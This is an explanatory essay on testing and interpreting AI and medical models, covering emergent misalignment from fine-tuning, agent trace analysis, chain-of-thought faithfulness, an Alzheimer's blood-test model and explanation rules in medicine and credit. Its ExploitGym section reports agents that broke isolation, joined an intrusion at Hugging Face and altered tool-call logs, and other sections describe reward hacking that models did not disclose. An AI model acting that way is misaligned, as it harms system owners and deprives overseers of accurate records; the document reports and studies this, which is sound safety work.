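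New models may still be susceptible. Gemma 4 had a Δ of 0.425 for deception, which is not apparent from its average. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Qwen3.8, the add-on reached the attention components of only 16 of the 64 layers, which may explain why so little changed. They also trained each combination only once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code reduced alignment in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and the more recent Qwen3.5-397B.

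The usual test, Betley and colleagues' eight questions, can miss a lot of misbehaviour even without special triggers. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on these questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the questions, and 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

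Misbehaviour can stay closely tied to the context in which a model learned it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but, like the normal model, refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

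It is also unclear how often ordinary company data causes such problems. Most of these experiments used answers that a language model had deliberately written to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written vulnerable code and poor maths answers, misalignment stayed below 1 per cent as long as the answers remained coherent. A firm whose old code contains honest mistakes may face less risk than one that trains on unchecked machine-written examples.

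### What a company can check before launch

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 6,000 replies from its customer service staff. It should keep the original model and give both versions the same questions, including many unrelated to banking. It should count deception, dangerous advice and discrimination separately, because a single score can hide a large change in one of them. If the training replies all begin with a case number and follow a fixed template, the bank should also ask the unrelated questions in that template, which is the easiest way to look for conditional misalignment.

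None of this requires access to the model's weights. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied the effect in GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and a customer can run similar experiments. The most informative one is to correct a sample of the replies, then train one copy of the model on the corrected sample and another on the same replies uncorrected. If only the second copy misbehaves, the fault lies in the replies. The bank should then correct the rest and retrain from the original model, because adding good examples to the faulty model might only hide the problem.

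The bank also needs to test enough answers to detect rare bad ones. If it asks eight questions 100 times each and sees no bad answers, the true rate on those questions could still be nearly 0.4 per cent, or almost 400 bad answers in 100,000 similar conversations.

With an open-weight model, the bank could score the replies in its training data with persona vectors before training and have staff read the highest-scoring ones. After training, it could compare persona features in the original model, the new one and a copy trained on corrected replies, if a suitable SAE exists. If the features become more active only in the model trained on uncorrected replies, the bank has reason to write more test questions in the style of the training data, even when every answer so far has been harmless. If the answers are bad but the features haven't changed, the bank should still postpone the launch.

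## Finding out why an agent acted as it did over a long task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading each result before choosing the next step. A bank can check a customer service reply by reading it, but an agent's work is harder to check because an early mistake may not become visible until much later. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. When it fails, somebody has to find out which step went wrong and why.

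### What a trace records

Developers usually start with a trace, which is a log of one run divided into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. The span records the operation's inputs, outputs and token counts, when it started and ended, and which larger operation it belonged to. A developer can work out the cost from the token counts.

Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The trace shows that it searched the shop's code, opened a test file instead of the billing program, made 14 model calls while editing that file, and then failed the shop's checks. If each call read 20,000 tokens at $3 per million, the detour cost 84 cents. The developer can see that the run went wrong when the agent opened the test file. The trace would explain that mistake if the search tool had returned only the test file, but not why the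 agent picked the wrong file if the search had listed both.

*Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of record operational observability and contrasts it with cognitive observability, the ability to recover the reasoning behind an agent's decisions.

### Reconstructing reasoning that the agent never wrote

Their tool, also called Watson, is for models that answer without writing a chain of thought first. Asking such a model to explain itself changes the prompt, which may change the answer. Rombaut and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 36 per cent on some tasks. Watson therefore does not interfere with the agent and works from the record afterwards.

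Watson gives the agent's prompt and answer to a surrogate, a second copy of the same model with the same settings, and has it write reasoning that connects the two. Some models can do this directly, by filling in the text between a given beginning and end. With other models, the surrogate answers the prompt again step by step, and Watson discards any attempt that ends in a different answer.

Many arguments could lead to the same answer, so Watson checks each one against the prompt. It hides one part of the prompt at a time, reruns the agent's model and measures how much the output's probabilities change. In one example, the model must identify which of three actions is wrong. The sentence about taking credit for a colleague's project gets an attribution of 0.55, and the one about helping a neighbour gets 0.10. Another language model then rejects any reasoning that focuses on the neighbour.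 Watson collects at least ten arguments that pass and summarises what they have in common.

This check shows which parts of the prompt mattered, but not how the model got from them to the answer. Two quite different arguments about the colleague's project could both pass. Watson produces a plausible account with some evidence behind it.

Rombaut and colleagues first tried Watson on two failures of AutoCodeRover, an agent that repairs reported software faults. In one, Watson's account focused on a test file. A developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, and the agent then found the right place. But the agent had already proposed changes to that test file, so the developer could have written the same hint without Watson. The other account was more useful because it never mentioned a function that the fault report had named as the place for the fix.

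A larger experiment included the right baseline, a hint written without Watson. A language model read the agent's answer, either alone or with Watson's account, and wrote a hint for the agent's next attempt. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench-lite, a set of 300 real software faults. AutoCodeRover found the right code in 75 of 103 cases with Watson and 71 without. Another agent, OpenHands, found it in 34 of 57 cases with Watson and 33 without. On general knowledge questions, averaged over three runs, Watson added 1.2 percentage points with the gap-filling method and 0.7 with the other. None of these gains was statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from a second look at the answer, which takes far less computation than reconstructing every decision ten times.

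Many newer models write out their reasoning. Rombaut and colleagues ran one of them, Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched on and then off. Watson's account matched the written reasoning in 212 of the 307 cases where both runs gave the same answer. They suggest that some mismatches may occur because the written reasoning is unfaithful, but Watson could equally be wrong, since nobody knows how the model reached either answer.

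### Reading 1,300 transcripts

The agents in the largest inquiry of this kind wrote down their reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for a total of six days.

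The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. So the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. For each relevant passage, the model wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The investigators read some of these passages themselves.

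To establish who did what and when, they first had to date the actions, because the transcripts gave only rough start and end times. Sometimes an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a web server. The investigators estimated the times in between:

t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is how many of those steps had passed. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20, with 40 steps in between, the tenth step happened at about 10:05. To test the method, the researchers hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur in clusters, which makes this test too easy, but the method is probably accurate enough to put most events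 in order.

The investigators then checked whether any agents were missing. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. The investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in this set, though OpenAI later traced six. They reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't establish that, since 99 successes are also consistent with a true rate just under 95 per cent, but the second set was clearly far more complete.

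Some of the records were also wrong. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had altered the recorded result of a tool call, and an early search for deception had missed these changes. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless METR received a different kind of log.

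### Why the agents joined in

To identify the agents' motives, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that marks ExploitGym answers. But 89 also showed an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so these labels alone don't show which motive mattered more. Asked for each agent's main motive, the model chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also gives learning how the scorer works as the most common reason in a summary of the investigation.

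OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The better argument for METR's reading is that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they believed there was no proper solution to find. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and reject any answer that didn't use the specified flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a check. A trace of the agents' actions would have shown hundreds of them studying a scorer for days, but only their written reasoning shows that they misunderstood how it worked.

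METR is fairly cautious about the result, saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer and that the investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The 100 agents were not a random sample of the 700, so early joiners may have had other reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same model. Readers would know much better how far to trust the figure of 60 if two people had independently labelled 50 random transcripts and compared their labels with the model's.

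OpenAI might have been able to prevent the incident without an explanation of the agents' motives. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the intrusion, an ordinary monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were exchanging messages through a store of software packages. But people misjudged the problem's importance, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

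A simple change may also reduce the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. Adding the instructions and software that customers get with OpenAI's coding tool Codex could cut the rate to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, it's unclear which of them helped.

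The written reasoning was more useful for finding out how the habit began. OpenAI searched records from training and found that agents had earned rewards for unauthorised shortcuts, which became more common as training went on. As with the goblins, changing a prompt could suppress the behaviour, but finding out which tasks had rewarded it required the training records.

### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

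All this assumes that the agents' reasoning reflects why they acted. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its own arithmetic incorrectly, which is one reason for doubt, but it wrote that explanation after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it might be more faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment,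 models learned during reinforcement learning to exploit planted flaws in the scoring. They exploited the flaws on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results mean that a model's failure to mention an influence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses a hint in 100 of 200 answers and mentions it in 25 of those 100. Of the 175 answers that don't mention the hint, it used the hint in 75, or 43 per cent. METR based its finding that agents were interested in the scorer on what they wrote. Its finding that they rarely tried to deceive humans deserves less confidence, because it rests largely on what they didn't write.

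Faithfulness also varies with the situation. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows that the problem also occurs without planted hints, by looking for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but still weren't entirely faithful.

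Written reasoning may explain a model's behaviour better on a long task than on a multiple-choice question. A model can pick option A because of a hint without writing anything down, but it can't easily plan several days of work that way. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues, also at METR, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative when the task is too complex for the model to do without it.

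The Hugging Face transcripts fit this argument. OpenAI found that its models reasoned very explicitly about trying to trick the scorer, and METR looked for signs that agents had disguised their reasoning but found none. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models had little reason to expect it to be graded.

That may not last. *Lie to Me* cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

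Changing an agent's written reasoning and seeing what it does next would be better evidence than the text alone. Researchers have tested written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes. The investigators could have taken an agent that was about to join the attack, removed its thoughts about the scorer and checked whether it still joined in a sealed copy of the test. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so METR couldn't run it.

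Most customers see less of a model's reasoning than METR did, because many companies show only a summary of it or none. OpenAI allowed METR to publish just 30 verbatim excerpts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning of open-weight models diverges from their final answers. Where the two differ, someone who sees only the answer may miss a motive stated in the reasoning.

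### When a low score reflects a faulty test

Transcripts can also reveal errors in the benchmark. The agent that started the main message board spent hours on its ExploitGym task before concluding that it was impossible. The agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to retrieve a piece of data, but the program discarded the output of the faulty code without using it. The benchmark would count this as a failure of the model, but the transcript shows that the task was impossible.

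It was probably not the only such task. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score 78 per cent. A model that solved 560 tasks would then score 62 per cent on the full benchmark but 80 per cent on the solvable tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

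The benchmark may also have counted some answers as correct when they did not use the specified flaw. Its creators estimate, according to METR, that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through that flaw. If the same share applies to tasks, at least 269 can't be solved as specified, which is 71 more than the number no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high or models solved some tasks by another route. OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw an agent had used, so it would have accepted those solutions.

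Faulty tasks do more damage in training, where the score becomes a reward. OpenAI describes a task that required an agent to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no setting for it. The agent used a workaround that OpenAI hadn't intended and earned the reward, which made it more likely to look for workarounds again.

A table of results is enough to identify the 198 unsolved tasks, but not to separate the impossible ones from the very hard ones. An agent's claim that a task is impossible isn't enough either, because the agent may simply have run out of ideas. A developer could read the end of one long attempt at each unsolved task and have an expert check any argument that the flaw can't work. At 20 minutes per task, this would take 66 hours, and the impossible tasks could then be removed from the benchmark.

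## An Alzheimer's blood test and what its model relied on

The impossible tasks in ExploitGym made models look worse than they were, but medical data can make a dangerous model look good. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk, although pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

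### Why the accuracy score hid the asthma rule

About 11 per cent of the patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose that only 5 per cent of those with asthma died, thanks to intensive care, but that 20 per cent would have died at home. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5 per cent risk would then be right about both the records and the test patients, who went to the same hospitals and received the same care. The asthma rule therefore improves the model's score. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would take away the intensive care that had kept asthmatic patients' risk low. Testing the model on another hospital's records wouldn't reveal the problem either, if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care.

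The researchers found the rule because one of their methods produced readable rules. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns might be hidden in them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment. The project instead chose logistic regression, which was simpler and less accurate. It had learned the asthma rule too, but anyone could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

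Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each x is one of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve a doctor can look at. A few terms cover pairs of facts. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could set it to zero without changing the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed both effects. The readable model was at least as accurate as the others that Caruana and colleagues tried on this data.

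Someone could also have run a simple check on the neural networks by changing "asthma" from no to yes in 100 patient records and watching the predicted risk fall. With only 46 facts per patient, a doctor could have checked them all in a day or two, and would have known which way most of them should move the risk. This is much harder for a blood test based on DNA, because each sample contains millions of fragments and no doctor knows what they should look like.

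### A model of DNA in the blood

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. Some carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags (methylation) differs between cell types, so a blood sample might show that certain brain cells are dying in unusual numbers.

Prima Mente, a company that uses AI to study brain diseases, built a model called Pleiades to read such fragments. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion weights. They trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one letter of DNA or a methyl group. Pleiades learned to predict the next token, much as a language model does, and can generate realistic fragments.

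Prima Mente added a classifier to Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease and trained it on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The classifier uses only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. It combines Pleiades' activations for the fragments in each region, then combines the regions into one result per person.

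Prima Mente didn't know which signals the classifier was using. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the company had to narrow down thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease), both to choose which ones to test in the laboratory and to move towards approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Prima Mente worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells this kind of analysis, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

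### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) starts with probes trained on Pleiades' last layer, the one the classifier reads. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's length and methylation, so the classifier had access to both. They were less accurate at identifying which part of the genome the fragment came from.

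To find out which of the two the classifier relied on, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

Fragment length depends partly on how DNA is packed in the cell. The DNA is wound around protein spools, with about 147 letters on each spool and a short linking stretch between spools. Enzymes tend to cut these linking stretches when a cell dies, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. An excess of shorter fragments suggests that something was different about the cells or how they died.

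Goodfire also looked at how Pleiades represents fragment length. Plotted in three dimensions, the activations form a U-shaped curve from short fragments to long ones. The researchers measured how sharply the curve bends to find lengths that the model might represent in more detail. According to the results section, it bends least at around 167 letters, but the discussion contradicts this by describing 167 as a peak. This inconsistency makes the curve's shape weak evidence about biology, but the researchers mainly used it to choose length ranges for the next step.

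That step was to build a much simpler model that uses only fragment length. The researchers calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of fragments shorter than the spool length, for each of 354 regions:

7 measures × 354 regions = 2,478 candidates

They then converted each person's values into ranks across the regions. Ranking removes some differences between laboratories. For example, if one laboratory's equipment shortens every fragment by five letters, the ranks stay the same. Ranking can't remove a difference that affects some regions more than others.

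With so many candidates and only 81 people, some will seem related to the disease by chance. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, about 124 will. The researchers drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, allowing repeats, and kept only the candidates that proved useful in at least 90 samples, which left eleven. This removes patterns that depend on two or three unusual people, but a coincidence that runs through the whole group would also show up in most of the samples.

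The final model is a logistic regression, the same kind of method that the pneumonia project chose:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

Here p is the predicted probability of Alzheimer's, the x's are the eleven measurements, and b and the weights w are numbers learned from the data. Anyone can read the weights, but the main test was whether the model also worked on people outside that data.

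### What 25 people can show

For this test, Goodfire used blood from 25 people in a separate study, OPTIMA. These people differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed the disease, and their samples may also have been collected or sequenced differently.

Goodfire reports the results as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a test ranks people:

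AUROC = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one person with the disease and one without, in which the test gives the person with the disease a higher score. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The share of people the test diagnoses correctly also depends on the score at which doctors call a result positive, so an AUROC of 0.84 doesn't mean that the test diagnoses 84 per cent of people correctly.

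Goodfire used the same procedure to build models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The results on the 25 people were:

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
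| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval is roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. For fragment length, it runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect. So length probably carries some information about who has Alzheimer's in this group, but the interval is too wide to show whether a test based on length would be useful or nearly useless.

The range is so wide because there were only 25 people. Suppose 12 of them had the disease and 13 didn't, which makes 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without. An AUROC of 0.78 then means that the model gave the higher score to the person with the disease in about 122 of those pairs. Each person with the disease belongs to 13 pairs, so if one such person went from the highest score to the lowest, the AUROC would drop by 0.08. This is more than the gain from adding methylation and cell type to fragment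 length, so that gain is weak evidence that the three kinds of measurement complement each other.

The claim that fragment length works better than methylation is also weaker than it looks. If the two results were independent, a gap of 0.23 or more would arise by chance about one time in six. Because both results come from the same 25 people, a proper comparison would look at how both models scored each person, but Goodfire gives no interval for the difference. A study would need around 380 people to narrow the interval for fragment length to about 0.05 on either side.

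Other research on methylation is mixed. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a 2020 pilot study of Finnish twins, found no significant methylation markers for memory performance, but attributed this partly to a method that covered too little of the genome. *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection* (2025), which analysed 219 blood plasma samples, claims that methylation can identify Alzheimer's. Goodfire's result of 0.55 doesn't refute that claim, because its interval reaches 0.79.

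### Disease or artefact

Even if fragment length predicts the diagnosis, it may have little to do with Alzheimer's. Goodfire acknowledges that length may track either the disease or a confounder, something else that differs between the two groups. For example, blood cells can burst and release long pieces of DNA if a sample stands too long before processing. If patients gave blood at a busy memory clinic and healthy volunteers gave theirs at a research centre with a laboratory next door, fragment length might indicate where the sample came from. Like the asthma rule, this pattern would be real in the data but would fail once hospitals used it.

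The result on OPTIMA is some evidence against this, since a mistake specific to the first study shouldn't help with the second. But OPTIMA was also an Oxford project, so the two studies may have recruited people and handled blood in similar ways.

Goodfire also tested the final model on people with and without Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. The researchers take this as a sign that the model responds specifically to Alzheimer's and could help tell the two diseases apart. But a model that relied on a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on the Parkinson's data. A better test would recruit patients with each disease at the same clinics and process all the blood together.

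The genes near the selected regions don't settle the question either. Goodfire found that some are known or plausible risk genes for Alzheimer's, but Prima Mente had chosen the regions because they differ between cell types relevant to the disease, so finding some was to be expected. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a model can learn what tends to occur together without learning what causes what. It applied SAEs to Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, and found plenty of organised biological knowledge but very little about which genes control which others.

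### Validation since January 2026, and a simpler blood test

Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of the fragment-length finding. Goodfire says the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow. The abstract of a later conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but no such test.

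Prima Mente is also testing Pleiades itself in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK, according to GEN, a biotechnology trade publication. The model is meant to help classify patients with suspected brain disease. GEN reports an 89 per cent "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 per cent when the model is combined with protein markers. It doesn't explain what counts as a success, so these figures can't be compared with the AUROCs above. They are also results for the full model, so they don't show that fragment length was the reason for its performance.

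Any new blood test also has to compete with existing ones. The best-known one measures p-tau217, a form of the protein tau. HealthDay's *Plasma p-tau217 can reliably detect preclinical Alzheimer disease* reports on a pooled analysis of 18 studies with 7,834 participants, in which the test had an AUROC of 0.87. Those studies looked for the protein amyloid in people who had no memory problems, while Goodfire's model predicts a doctor's diagnosis. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease* (2025) also examined a two-step approach, in which a brain scan or a spinal fluid test confirms a positive result. The p-tau217 test has far more evidence behind it, so researchers would need to find out whether measuring fragment length adds anything for people who have already had that test.

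The discovery might not have required looking inside Pleiades. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, and Goodfire drew on their work when it chose its measures. It also showed that the same procedure is easy to run on several kinds of measurement. Someone who had tried length, methylation and cell type side by side on the 81 people might have arrived at the same model without an SAE. Goodfire responds that nobody had systematically tried this for Alzheimer's, and that studying Pleiades led it to length, although the literature had emphasised methylation. As with Monitor and the Bible verses, examining the internals produced an unexpected hypothesis. Neither company has published what this cost.

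### Whether doctors need an explanation

Doctors and philosophers have argued for years about whether a hospital should use a model that nobody can explain. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients. They prefer rigorous validation on data from both the original source and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations.

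The philosopher Alex London had made a similar case in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They use both because the drugs work. London argued that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, checking that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works.

An explanation may do harm if it creates false confidence. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an article in *Science* by Babic and colleagues. They call what people gain from an explanation made up after the fact for an opaque model "ersatz understanding", because the model's output still comes from its own process. The Alzheimer's model raises a related problem, since a doctor who learns that a patient has unusually short fragments in eleven regions of the genome can't do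 much with that information. Nobody yet knows what fragment lengths to expect in those regions in a healthy person of the same age.

The pneumonia study is the best reply to these arguments, because reading the model revealed the danger of the asthma rule before anyone was hurt. The rule would have passed even rigorous validation on hospital records, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed the problem, but with the invented death rates above, sending 100 asthmatic patients home would have caused 15 deaths. Caruana and colleagues point out that it's usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

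London's comparison with drugs also works less well for a model that has only been tested on records. In a drug trial, researchers give people the drug and observe what happens to them, while a test on records never shows what happens when doctors act on the model. In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), London himself stresses that problems in medical practice and in how health systems are organised affect the data developers use to build models. The asthma rule is a clear example of this.

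An explanation can also help researchers decide which trial to run, a use Goodfire calls hypothesis triage. Now that they suspect fragment length, researchers could leave blood from the same people standing for one, four and eight hours and see whether the model's scores change. The experiment would be small and cheap, but without the explanation researchers would have had little reason to try it. When Goodfire announced a collaboration with the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, it said more broadly that interpretability should help find spurious correlations in medical models. Mayo has a financial interest in the technology.

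The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues object to requiring explanations before a model can be used, and they mainly criticize explanations of single predictions that are added afterwards. The pneumonia model needed no added explanation because its curves are the calculation itself. Goodfire's analysis is an explanation after the fact, but the researchers used it to choose what to test, not to justify a diagnosis to doctors, and the next study should show whether it is wrong.

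The real disagreement is about a model that nobody can explain but that has passed a proper trial, in which doctors at many hospitals acted on its advice. Withholding it could lead to deaths, so London's argument is strong here. But a trial only covers the conditions at the time, and its result may no longer hold if hospitals later change whom they send to intensive care or a laboratory buys a new machine for processing blood. Unless people know what the model relies on, they can't tell which changes matter and have to keep checking its results.

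### What the FDA asks

US rules allow both approaches. By law, some software that gives doctors recommendations doesn't count as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't oversee it as one. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. One is that the software must let doctors independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

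The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated it and what data they used, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. The software should show what is relevant to each patient, including any missing information. None of this requires an account of the model's internals. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that the 2022 version asked for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, while the new one accepts a summary of the general approach, which is easier to provide for machine learning.

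A general summary isn't always enough, however. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and describe its purpose and users clearly. But doctors can't see exactly which information it uses, whether the test data was independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced a recommendation. The FDA therefore treats the program as a device, which puts it under the agency's oversight but doesn't forbid it. The readable pneumonia model could show a doctor the key variables for each patient, but it might still be treated as a device because the FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions.

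An explanation wouldn't make this difference for the Alzheimer's test, because another of the four conditions rules out software that analyses patterns from a DNA sequencer. Both Pleiades and the model with eleven measurements would therefore almost certainly count as devices, however well doctors understood them.

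## Giving reasons for credit decisions

Applicants who are refused a loan have a right to reasons, however accurate the lender's model is. A hospital, by contrast, might accept a model that nobody can explain if it has passed a proper trial. Suppose a bank wants a language model to read loan applications, including payslips, bank statements and the applicant's account of what the money is for, and to answer "approve" or "refuse". Before it lets the model decide, the bank has to know what reasons it would give the people it turns down.

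### What US law counts as a reason

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its reasons or explain how to ask for them. WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, a law firm's summary, quotes the requirement that the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Under Regulation B, a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low.

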